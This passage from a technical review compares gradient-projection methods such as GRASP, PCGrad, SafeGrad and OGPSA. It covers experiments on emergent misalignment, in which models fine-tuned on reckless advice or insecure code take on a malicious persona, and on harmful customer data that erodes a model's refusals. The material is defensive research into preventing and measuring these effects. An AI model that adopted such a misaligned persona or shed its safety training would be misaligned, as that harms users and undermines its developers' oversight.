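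Every fine-tuned model gave less substantive financial advice than the original, so by this measure, training taught no skill that GRASP could preserve. GRASP reversed 55% of the political drift and 24% of the loss in content, but anything that weakened the fine-tuning would also tend to move both scores back toward the original. Comparing GRASP with a shorter ordinary run, or one with a lower learning rate, would show whether it did more than weaken the fine-tuning.

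In both experiments, the activation baseline ablated directions at only 10 of the 28 layers, chosen for how well they separated labeled examples, whereas GRASP blocked a direction in each of 196 matrices across all 28. The other 18 layers could still write the ablated directions back into the residual stream. GRASP's lead might therefore shrink or disappear if the ablation covered every layer, though Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret it as a benefit of intervening on gradients.

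### Nadaf's training-time experiments

Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on reckless financial advice. The persona subspace was the one found with contrasting system prompts in layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf saved it before training any misaligned model.

For the activation version, Nadaf projected the subspace out of the residual stream at those three layers throughout training, then lifted the ablation before testing so that the results would reflect only what the weights had learned. The test used 83 questions and excluded answers about finance, so that bad financial advice wouldn't count as broad misalignment.

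For the gradient version, Nadaf trained LoRA additions BA to only two types of matrix, the attention output and the feed-forward output, which write into the residual stream. The intervention changed the gradient of the factor B at every step:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

The columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers, at most 12. If B starts at zero and training uses plain gradient descent, UᵀB stays zero, so UᵀBA also stays zero however much A changes. This rule therefore avoids the leak that GRASP has when LoRA trains both factors, though AdamW can still cause a small leak. Nadaf also tried the reverse, keeping only UUᵀ∇B instead of removing it.

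| Training | Misaligned | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seven matrix types | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Ordinary, two matrix types | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona component of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

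With the activation ablation, none of the 2,100 answers from three training runs counted as misaligned. The answers also became more coherent, so incoherent text doesn't explain the result. After a second pass through the data, the misalignment rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. The ablation also prevented misalignment when Nadaf trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, where the rate with ordinary training was 25.9%.

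The subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant persona, so the ablation might have worked by disturbing ordinary assistant behavior. Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing the overlap and again found no misalignment.

The random control is weaker than it looks. It removed the same number of directions, but four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream contain only about 0.08% of a typical activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. The control shows that removing a few arbitrary directions is harmless, but not what would happen if training removed other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Nadaf also used the same random subspace in all three runs.

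The persona directions did affect misalignment, even though the gradient version failed. When Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each of the three layers to the original model's activations, misaligned answers rose to 45.4% at the highest dose that kept the text coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model's activations during inference removed about a third of its misalignment, while projecting out a random subspace had no effect.

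When weight updates could write only along the persona directions, training still produced 11.5% misalignment. No matching run restricted the updates to 12 random output directions, so part of this result may reflect what any small set of directions can do. Training can evidently produce misalignment through the persona directions or without them.

### Did ablation remove the intended skill?

When Nadaf ablated the activations, narrow adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the 5-percentage-point loss Nadaf had set as the limit before the experiment. The ablation appears to have removed the trained skill along with the misalignment.

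Nadaf argues that the measure of adherence can't support this conclusion, because it uses the same alignment score as the measure of misalignment. An answer outside finance counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. A finance answer counts as adherent if it scores below 50, because the model was supposed to learn to give reckless advice. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will reduce both numbers to zero, whatever happens to the model's abilities.

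Nadaf also ablated the subspace while training a model on good medical advice, and that model kept an adherence of 1.000. This apparently good result has the same problem. For a model trained on good advice, an answer counts as adherent if its alignment score is at least 50, so higher alignment scores guarantee high adherence. The number of eligible answers also differed between runs, with 824 for ordinary training, 236 for the ablated models and 39 for the model trained on good advice.

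A better test would check whether the ablated model can still write as a bad character when someone requests it. Nadaf had 120 prompts for this, including requests for villain dialogue and explanations of malware, but didn't run them on the ablated model. The ablation may have removed either a tendency toward misalignment or the ability to represent bad characters at all.

Insecure code avoids much of this difficulty because a developer can count vulnerabilities without using an alignment score. Nadaf describes such an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They projected out a persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random control, and the model kept its coding skill. Activation ablation therefore doesn't have to destroy the narrow skill,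 though it didn't eliminate the misalignment in that model.

### Why the gradient results differ

The table lists the gradient projections from both studies, including Nadaf's earlier attempt to block directions taken from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Rates are comparable only within a row because the tests differed between rows.

| Source of the blocked directions | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned, ordinary training | Misaligned, gradient projection |
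|---|---|---|---|
| Each matrix's own weight change (GRASP) | Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Each matrix's own weight change (GRASP) | Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Labeled activations, two passes | Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Activations under contrasting system prompts | Bad financial advice | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Shared weight changes of three misaligned models | Bad financial advice | 22.6% | 20.9% |

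The source of the direction is the best-supported explanation. In both studies, removing directions taken from activations from the gradient made little difference by the end of training, possibly because of the effect of later layers. But taking directions from weights wasn't enough either. Nadaf's projection cut the share of the update in the shared weight directions to 0.08%, so it did block those directions, but misalignment still fell by less than two percentage points.

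GRASP's directions are specific to each matrix and dataset, while Nadaf blocked the same eight output directions in every matrix. GRASP also blocks more of the weight change that training would otherwise produce. Its leading component accounted for about 60% of the variance of the weight change in the medical experiment, compared with 17.1% of the update for Nadaf's shared weight directions and about 0.3% of the weight change for the persona directions. The effects on misalignment follow the same order, with GRASP's the largest and the persona directions' the smallest. These shares come from different models and slightly different calculations, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it would be easy to test.

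**One-sided or two-sided projection.** GRASP blocks changes in the output along u for only one input direction v, while Nadaf blocked them for every input. The gradient G′ left by Nadaf's rule satisfies uᵀG′v = 0 for all v, including the v that GRASP uses. Nadaf's projection is therefore stricter for the same u, so its failure can't be due to leaving too many inputs unblocked. Restricting the input direction could still affect how well the model learns the intended skill, since blocking only one direction leaves more ways to learn it.

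Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained seven types of matrix, while Nadaf trained two in the gradient experiments, and both applied the projection to every type they trained. Training only those two types produced almost as much misalignment as training all seven (26.7% against 27.7%), so the two are enough to create the problem. Misalignment may still develop mainly through the other five types when they are also trained, and GRASP may work by blocking it there. Restricting GRASP to Nadaf's two types would test this.

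The type of data alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because GRASP reduced misalignment fivefold on bad medical advice, which resembles Nadaf's financial advice. But the model in the medical experiment had about a ninth as many parameters as Nadaf's and started with a misalignment rate of 2.7%, so its misalignment may have been easier to reduce.

Drake and Eberstadt show how much these conditions can matter. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, LoRA training on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for reducing the loss, and that this shortcut is less necessary when training can change all the weights. When they fully fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, ablating its own persona direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. So activation ablation can leave about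 half of the misalignment in place, although it removed all of it in Nadaf's model.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a slightly different intervention on the activations, steering the model away from the persona direction during training. This raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Random controls stayed at or below the ordinary rate, and the result held across three training runs at each size. Projection sets the persona component to exactly zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push it well below zero, which gives training something to compensate for. This difference may explain the increase. It also means that a good result from one activation method doesn't show that another will work.

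### An experiment to separate the explanations

Running GRASP on Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model with the same financial data would be the most informative next experiment. Ordinary training in that setup produces hundreds of misaligned answers in a sample of 2,100, so even a moderate improvement would be easy to detect. If GRASP failed, the disagreement would probably be due to the model or the data.

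If GRASP succeeded, the experimenter could change one feature of the method at a time. Blocking each matrix's same u for every input would test the form of the projection. Training only the two output matrices would test the choice of matrices. Replacing u with Nadaf's persona direction, and then with Jᵀu, which accounts for the later layers, would test the source of the direction. If Jᵀu worked where the plain persona direction failed, Nadaf's negative result would come from the conversion into weight space, not from gradient projection itself.

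A fair comparison of gradient and activation interventions should remove the same directions at the same places in the model. For every matrix that writes into the residual stream, the experimenter could project the leading output direction out of either the matrix's gradient or the activations just after it writes. Both versions should train until they reach the same skill score, because a model that has learned less overall will also look less misaligned. A further run could block the second to fifth singular directions to test whether removing any large part of the update works equally well.

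This comparison should use insecure code and the 32-billion-parameter coding model, even though the model's ordinary misalignment rate of 4.0% means the comparison would need many more than 800 answers. Skill in this setup is measured as the share of test programs with vulnerabilities, so an intervention that raised alignment scores everywhere wouldn't automatically count as destroying the skill.

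## What multi-task learning shows about conflicting gradients

Researchers have tested gradient projection most thoroughly in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Each task has its own loss, and the simplest method minimizes their sum. Because the tasks share weights, a step that lowers one loss can raise another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two tasks' losses, a small step against g₁ with learning rate η changes the second task's loss by about −η(g₁·g₂). When the inner product is negative, the second loss rises, and the gradients conflict. Several methods project the conflicting part out of the gradient, using the same formula as GRASP.

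### How PCGrad works

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known of these methods, PCGrad. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for every task. It then compares each gradient g_i with the other tasks' gradients in random order. Whenever g_i·g_j is negative, it replaces g_i with

g_i − (g_i·g_j/‖g_j‖²) g_j

and otherwise leaves g_i alone. Finally, it adds up the modified gradients and passes the sum to the optimizer.

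For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), so that g₁·g₂ = −1. Projecting g₂ out of g₁ gives (0.5, 0.5), and projecting g₁ out of g₂ gives (0, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1.5). A step against this sum lowers task 1's loss by 0.5 and task 2's by 1, per unit of learning rate. A step against the plain sum, (0, 1), also lowers task 2's loss by 1 but leaves task 1's unchanged.

Part of this advantage comes from taking a longer step. If we shrink PCGrad's step to the length of the plain one, it lowers the losses by 0.32 and 0.63, for a total of 0.95 instead of 1. No step of the same length can lower the total loss more than the plain gradient step, so PCGrad can then only change how the improvement is divided between the tasks. Adam can also undo the projection here, as it did with GRASP. Its first step turns (0.5, 1.5) into (1, 1), which doesn't improve task 2 at all.

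Yu and colleagues proved that, with two tasks, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1). They assumed that both losses are convex and differentiable, that the gradient of their sum is Lipschitz with constant L (it changes by at most L times the distance moved), and that the step size η is at most 1/L.

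The second outcome can be far from the minimum. Suppose a single weight θ has the losses θ² and (θ − 1)². Their sum is smallest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At θ = 0.1, the gradients are 0.2 and −1.8. They are exactly opposed, so each projection removes the whole gradient and PCGrad stops there, with a summed loss of 0.82. Yu and colleagues point out that exact opposition is unlikely in real training, where gradients have many entries and are estimated from small, noisy batches.

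They also derived conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower summed loss than one ordinary step. Let φ be the angle between the gradients, let ℓ be a lower bound on the curvature along the ordinary step, and let

ξ = (1 − cos²φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖²/‖g₁ + g₂‖²

The conditions are

- cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), so the gradients must conflict strongly and differ in size
- ℓ ≥ ξL, so the curvature must be high
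- η ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL), so the learning rate must be high

Since ξ is never negative, the last condition requires η to be at least 2/ℓ. On a quadratic loss, an ordinary step of that size overshoots so far that the loss doesn't fall. The convergence theorem requires a learning rate of at most 1/L, so no learning rate satisfies both theorems. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may help in other cases too. But in the case they cover, lowering the learning rate would also help.

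PCGrad's original results looked very good. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 classification tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for 20 separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a specialized architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, PCGrad combined with another multi-task architecture had the best score on eight of nine measures.

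PCGrad's largest gains were on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks for reinforcement learning. It learned every task in a set of 10 and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of either set. Training a separate agent for each task eventually matched PCGrad's results, but needed about 2 million more samples for the set of 10 and 15 million more for the set of 50.

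### CAGrad and GradOPS

The weights at which PCGrad stops are all Pareto-stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, so no small step improves every task to first order. There are usually many such points, and where PCGrad ends up can depend on where it started. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that handles conflicts but still minimizes the average loss.

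Their method, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for the step d that most improves whichever task improves least:

maximize min_i (g_i·d) subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

In the two-task example, g₀ = (0, 0.5). With c = 0.5, the solution is d = (0.25, 0.5), which lowers both losses by 0.25. Solving for d directly would be impractical for a network with millions of weights, but an equivalent problem has only one unknown per task.

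Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent. As c grows very large, CAGrad approaches MGDA, an older method that follows the shortest weighted average of the task gradients and stops at any Pareto-stationary point. For c below 1, CAGrad can stop only where g₀ = 0. To see why, square the constraint and rearrange it:

g₀·d ≥ ½‖d‖² + ½(1 − c²)‖g₀‖²

With a learning rate η of at most one over the Lipschitz constant, a step lowers the average loss by at least η(g₀·d) − ½η‖d‖². By the inequality above, this bound is at least ½η(1 − c²)‖g₀‖². If the loss has a lower bound, the total decrease is finite, so ‖g₀‖ must shrink toward zero. On a non-convex loss, the result may still be a poor local minimum.

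*Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fixes a different problem, which is that PCGrad's projections can undo one another when there are three or more tasks. Its method, GradOPS, checks whether a gradient conflicts with any other and, if so, removes the gradient's component in the subspace that the other gradients span. The modified gradient is then orthogonal to all the others, regardless of the order of projection.

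Suppose g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (−1, 1, 0) and g₃ = (0, −1, 1). PCGrad projects g₂ out of g₁ to get (0.5, 0.5, 0), which conflicts with g₃ although g₁ did not. Projecting out g₃ as well gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which conflicts with g₂ again. GradOPS produces (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is orthogonal to both g₂ and g₃. The table shows how much each summed step lowers the three losses per unit of learning rate. PCGrad's result depends on the order of projections, and this is its worst case.

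| Rule | Summed step | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PCGrad, worst order | (0.5, 0.25, 1.75) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| GradOPS | (0.33, 0.83, 1.83) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

PCGrad raises task 2's loss here, although a step along the plain sum of the gradients would have left it unchanged. To first order, a GradOPS step never raises any task's loss. With a small enough learning rate, GradOPS converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but unlike CAGrad, it isn't guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the average loss. If every projected gradient is zero, GradOPS uses MGDA instead.

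Zhu and colleagues also multiply each projected gradient by a weight that depends on how much the combined step already helps that task. A single setting, α, controls these weights, and negative values favor the tasks that benefit least. On three prediction tasks from US census data, the average AUROC was 0.9333 for the plain sum, 0.9365 for PCGrad, 0.9371 for GradOPS without the weights, and 0.9396 with α = −3. The weighting raised the average more than the stricter projection did. The researchers tried 100 sets of fixed weights on the projected gradients but didn't report a similar search on the original gradients, so the experiment doesn't show that the projection was necessary.

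### Conflicts return at the next step

These rules remove conflicts from the current update, but the gradients at the next step may conflict just as much. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often gradients conflict. They trained networks on four image datasets and recorded the cosine between every pair of task gradients throughout training, before any projection. They counted the pairs with cosines below a small negative threshold, between −0.01 and −0.04 depending on the dataset. Under ordinary training, these made up about 13% of pairs on the easiest dataset and about 30% on the other three.

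The table shows how much each method reduced the number of conflicting pairs relative to ordinary joint training. Negative numbers are increases. The last two columns use ordinary training on a modified network.

| Dataset | PCGrad | CAGrad | MGDA | Most conflicted layers separated | Random layers separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Fashion+MNIST | 3.7% | −0.1% | 7.8% | 69.8% | −52.9% |
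| CityScapes | −0.9% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 79.4% | −24.8% |
| NYUv2 | 3.4% | −1.9% | −8.0% | 84.4% | −31.1% |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.9% | 0.1% | −7.0% | 57.2% | 46.4% |

PCGrad never reduced conflicts by more than 4%, which shows that projecting the update has little effect on the conflict in later gradients. This doesn't prove that PCGrad failed, because conflict alone is a poor measure of success. At the minimum of two tasks' summed loss, g₁ + g₂ = 0, so the gradients are exactly opposed unless both are zero. A well-trained network can therefore have more conflict than a badly trained one.

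Shi and colleagues proposed removing the conflict by changing the network. Their method, Recon, first trains normally, often for the first quarter of a run, and counts the conflicts in each layer. It then gives every task its own copy of the most conflicted layers, so the tasks' gradients can't conflict there, and trains the new network from scratch. Like GRASP, Recon uses a first training run to find where to intervene in a second.

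Separating random layers usually increased conflict in the layers that remained shared, so the choice of layers mattered. But on PASCAL-Context, separating random layers achieved most of the reduction in conflict. Conflict also depended more on the architecture than on the data. Recon picked similar layers at different stages of training and on different datasets.

Performance improved too. The next table gives the average change in task scores relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

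| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary with Recon | PCGrad | PCGrad with Recon | CAGrad | CAGrad with Recon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Fashion+MNIST | −0.94% | −0.33% | −1.04% | +0.04% | −0.90% | −0.04% |
| CityScapes | −79.32% | −12.63% | −78.39% | −14.92% | −53.81% | −7.38% |
| NYUv2 | +0.75% | +4.14% | +2.02% | +3.87% | +3.74% | +5.80% |
| PASCAL-Context | −4.82% | −0.66% | −4.59% | −0.55% | −4.37% | −0.76% |

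Recon made the shared network only 0.5% larger on NYUv2 and 14% larger on CityScapes. Once the conflicted layers were separate, PCGrad did about as well as ordinary training, which suggests that it had little left to fix. But the exact choice of layers may matter less than the random controls suggest. On Multi-Fashion+MNIST, where each image combines a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, PCGrad was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points less accurate when the last layers were separated than when Recon selected the layers.

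### Comparisons with tuned weighted sums

The simplest way to handle competing tasks is to minimize a weighted sum of their losses and tune the weights. PCGrad is closely related to this. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the task losses at every step. For two conflicting gradients, its step is

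(1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

In the example with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), this is 2g₁ + 1.5g₂ = (0.5, 1.5), as before. PCGrad gives the larger weight to the task with the smaller gradient. If the weights stay roughly constant during training, a fixed weighted sum should have the same effect.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese, using a small network so that the two languages would interfere with each other. For the weighted sum, they trained 54 models, covering nine mixtures of the languages at six learning rates. When they plotted the French loss against the Chinese loss, the best of these models formed a curve of trade-offs between the two. PCGrad, MGDA and the other specialized methods all landed on this curve, so they did no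 better than the weighted sum. In most runs, the weights these methods implied for the two languages barely changed during training.

With French and Romanian, overfitting mattered because Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A weighted sum with weights of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best test results for both languages at once. The specialized methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

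Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same time to train a network four times as deep improved results on both languages.

Kurin and colleagues compared the specialized methods with an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the task losses. They added standard regularization, such as dropout and a penalty on large weights, and tuned it for every method. No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum on three image datasets or on Meta-World. On the 50-task version of Meta-World, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. They suspect earlier studies underestimated the plain sum on Meta-World by not normalizing the rewards. Some of their own comparisons used only three runs per method, so small advantages for PCGrad remain possible.

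Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 attributes to predict, show how tuning can create false differences. Xin and colleagues collected three other studies that reported errors for both PCGrad and the weighted sum. The two methods differed by at most 0.03 percentage points within each study, but the weighted sum's error ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% across the studies. A researcher who compared a well-tuned new method with a baseline from someone else's study could easily see an improvement that the method didn't cause.

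The two papers disagree about whether the task weights need tuning. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, whereas Xin and colleagues found them poor on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes. There, the loss for labeling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best compromises gave the labeling task less than a fifth of the weight. Recon's large gain on CityScapes may therefore have come partly from compensating for badly chosen weights. Its ordinary baseline used equal weights, and nearly all of that baseline's 79% deficit came from one measure of depth error.

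### What weighted sums cannot reach

A solution is Pareto-optimal if no task can improve without another getting worse. If every task's loss is convex, each Pareto-optimal solution minimizes some weighted sum of the losses, so tuning the weights can find any of these solutions. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this guarantee can fail.

For example, suppose only three models are possible, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. The third is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse on one task. With weights w and 1 − w, the three weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. The smaller of the first two is never above 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third model. The same happens whenever the curve of best compromises bulges away from the origin.

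*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies when this occurs. It shows that the set of achievable losses can consist of several surfaces, and it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for weighted sums to reach every Pareto-optimal point when the network is too small to fit all the tasks. Its experiments on a real dataset also suggest that specialized methods help find balanced solutions.

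This doesn't contradict the findings of Xin and colleagues, whose networks may not have had any important compromises that weighted sums couldn't reach. PCGrad and MGDA can stop at such compromises because they stop at Pareto-stationary points, but neither lets the developer choose which point. Specialized methods may therefore be useful when a developer needs a balanced model and no weighted sum produces one, though the developer would have to try weighted sums first to find out.

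### Conflicts are rare when pretraining language models

Most of these experiments used small networks and images, but Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, looked for conflicts while pretraining language models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text, treating each language or kind of text as a task. The cosine between two tasks' gradients started high and fell during training, but it rarely dropped below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad performed about the same as mixing the data, since it changes nothing when gradients don't conflict.

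PiKE instead adjusts how much of each batch comes from each task. It raises the share of tasks with large average gradients and lowers the share of tasks whose gradients vary a lot between examples. On the English text, PiKE raised average accuracy on four question-answering tests from 46.4% with an equal mixture to 47.6%. Accuracy reached 48.1% when PiKE started from a mixture other researchers had already tuned.

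Tasks can compete even when their gradients rarely conflict, because each batch holds a limited number of examples. When Li and colleagues trained a model on English, Hindi and German, PiKE lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.13 to 9.49 on English but raised it from 9.29 to 13.87 on German. A version of PiKE designed for fairness reduced this imbalance.

Gradients from different tasks are likely to agree during pretraining on varied text, since knowledge of language helps with all the tasks. Fine-tuning a model on data that works against its earlier safety training could produce more conflict. The models in PiKE are also much smaller than the ones developers now deploy. PiKE's measurements are a good reason to check whether conflicts exist before adding a method to remove them, but they don't show how common conflicts are in fine-tuning.

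### An unwanted behavior has no loss of its own

In multi-task learning, the developer wants every loss to fall, and a conflict between gradients means that lowering one loss would raise another. Fine-tuning on insecure code has only one loss, and the malicious persona helps to lower it, as the trait did in the two-weight model. PCGrad would find no conflict and change nothing, so GRASP has to select what to remove by its size.

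If a developer can measure the behavior with a differentiable loss, that loss could serve as the second task. Let g₁ = (1, 0) be the gradient of the training loss and g₂ = (−1, 1) the gradient of a loss that rises with the behavior. PCGrad's step, (0.5, 1.5), would lower both losses, so it would also reduce the behavior below its level before fine-tuning. Gradient projection uses only the modified g₁, (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the training loss and leaves the behavior unchanged. Developers use the same one-sided rule to protect safety training.

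*Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise between these rules. At each step, the method picks one task at random, choosing important tasks more often. It leaves that task's gradient intact and projects the conflicting part out of the others. On a driving dataset, this improved object detection by up to 4.6% over PCGrad. However, both objectives still contribute gradients, so this method also trains against the behavior instead of only preventing its growth.

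PCGrad also removes a component only when it does harm, whereas GRASP removes it regardless of sign, so GRASP blocks updates that would weaken the behavior as well as those that would strengthen it. If GRASP blocked only the strengthening updates, the weights would drift steadily along the blocked direction, away from their pretrained values, even if the average gradient had no component along that direction. This is because gradients from small batches are noisy, and the rule would discard the random components that strengthen the behavior while keeping those that weaken it.

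Recon's measurements suggest that the projection has to continue throughout training, because the next gradient can contain the same component that was just removed.

The comparisons with weighted sums apply most directly when the developer has examples of good behavior. Mixing those examples into the training data is itself a weighted sum, and it matched CAFT on insecure code. A new projection method should have to beat a well-tuned mixture like this. If nobody can identify the behavior in advance, there is no second loss to add, and the case for GRASP is stronger. Even then, researchers should tune the learning rate and training length of the ordinary run as carefully as those of the GRASP run, since PCGrad's advantage largely disappeared when its baselines were properly tuned.

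## Using projection to protect safety and general skills

Gradient projection can also preserve behavior that developers want. Fine-tuning on a customer's data can weaken a model's refusals, and safety training can make a model worse at following instructions. In both cases, developers can remove the component of each update that would disturb the desired behavior. This works only if they protect the right directions, and it slows learning when the new task needs those directions.

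### Orthogonal gradient descent

This use of projection comes from continual learning, which trains a model on one task after another and tries to keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradients of the model's outputs on examples from old tasks. It then removes the component of each new gradient that lies in the span of the stored ones, so the outputs on those examples stay the same to first order.

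Related methods differ in what they store. GEM keeps old examples and blocks only the steps that would raise an old task's loss. GPM keeps the main directions of each layer's inputs, much as Adam-NSCL does. For a language model with 7 billion weights, one gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so storing a hundred would take 1.4 terabytes. Methods for language models therefore usually summarize many examples in one or a few directions.

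### Protecting refusals from a customer's data

When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, a small share of harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) assumes that the company has about 100 trusted safety examples. At each step, it computes a gradient g_user on the customer's data and a gradient g_align on the safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the component of g_user along g_align, using the same formula as PCGrad, and otherwise leaves g_user unchanged. It then adds ρg_align, where ρ is usually 1, and updates the weights with the sum. SafeGrad gives safety priority by modifying only the customer's gradient, whereas PCGrad would modify both.

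The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original and current models' word probabilities on the safety examples, so it penalizes any change in how the model responds to them. The alternative, the ordinary training loss, rewards only the words of a given refusal.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment classification, with 5% to 25% of them harmful. They sent the model 1,000 harmful requests and counted the answers that a separate safety model flagged. The accuracy column shows the average across five proportions of harmful data.

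| Training | Harmful answers, 5% harmful data | Harmful answers, 25% harmful data | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety prompt added only at use | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing in safety examples worked well when the data contained few harmful examples but failed when it contained many, whereas SafeGrad worked in both cases. SafeGrad kept harmful answers to an average of 2.9% on Llama 3 8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. When the customer's task was grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

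It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Even then, the projection removes a component only 16% as long as the customer's gradient. If the two gradients were equally long and had a cosine of −0.05, adding them without projection would still lower the alignment loss 95% as fast as SafeGrad does. The projection matters much more when the customer's gradient is far longer. At the same cosine, the plain sum raises the alignment loss once the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the alignment gradient. This could easily happen early in training, because the KL loss and its gradient are both zero until the model starts to change.

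With only 10 safety examples, 4.6% of answers were harmful when SafeGrad used the KL loss, compared with 31.5% when it used the ordinary loss. Yi and colleagues didn't test the KL loss without the projection, so the KL loss might explain most of SafeGrad's advantage.

The comparison that comes closest to testing the projection uses the ordinary loss and 20% harmful data. With SafeGrad, 11.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 32.7% when the same number of safety examples were mixed into the training data. But SafeGrad gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, while 100 safety examples mixed with 1,000 others make up only about a tenth of the data. A weighted sum with a larger safety weight might close the gap without projection.

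SafeGrad also needs more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. It used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of graphics memory, compared with 7.3, mostly because the KL loss requires running the original model too. SafeGrad with the ordinary loss used 14.4 gigabyte-hours.

### Protecting general skills from safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reverses the roles. Its method, OGPSA, trains a model to refuse harmful requests and protects general skills. It computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones, then turns them into a pair of orthogonal unit vectors, the columns of U. Each safety gradient g becomes

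g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The step against g′ lowers the safety loss fastest among all steps of the same length that leave the two reference losses unchanged to first order. Let v be any such step of length 1. Since v is orthogonal to the columns of U, g·v = g′·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g′·v is at least −‖g′‖, and v = −g′/‖g′‖ reaches that value.

Like GRASP, OGPSA removes the component whatever its sign, so it also discards the part of a safety update that would have improved general skills.

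The researchers trained two models on 10,000 safety examples using ordinary fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), or fine-tuning followed by DPO. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Toxic requests refused | Resistance to jailbreaks | Short factual questions | Instruction following |
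|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0 | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 64.2 | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Safety fine-tuning with general data | 26.6 | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| Safety fine-tuning with GPM | 61.6 | 86.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| Safety fine-tuning with OGPSA | 57.6 | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| Safety fine-tuning, then DPO | 65.8 | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 |
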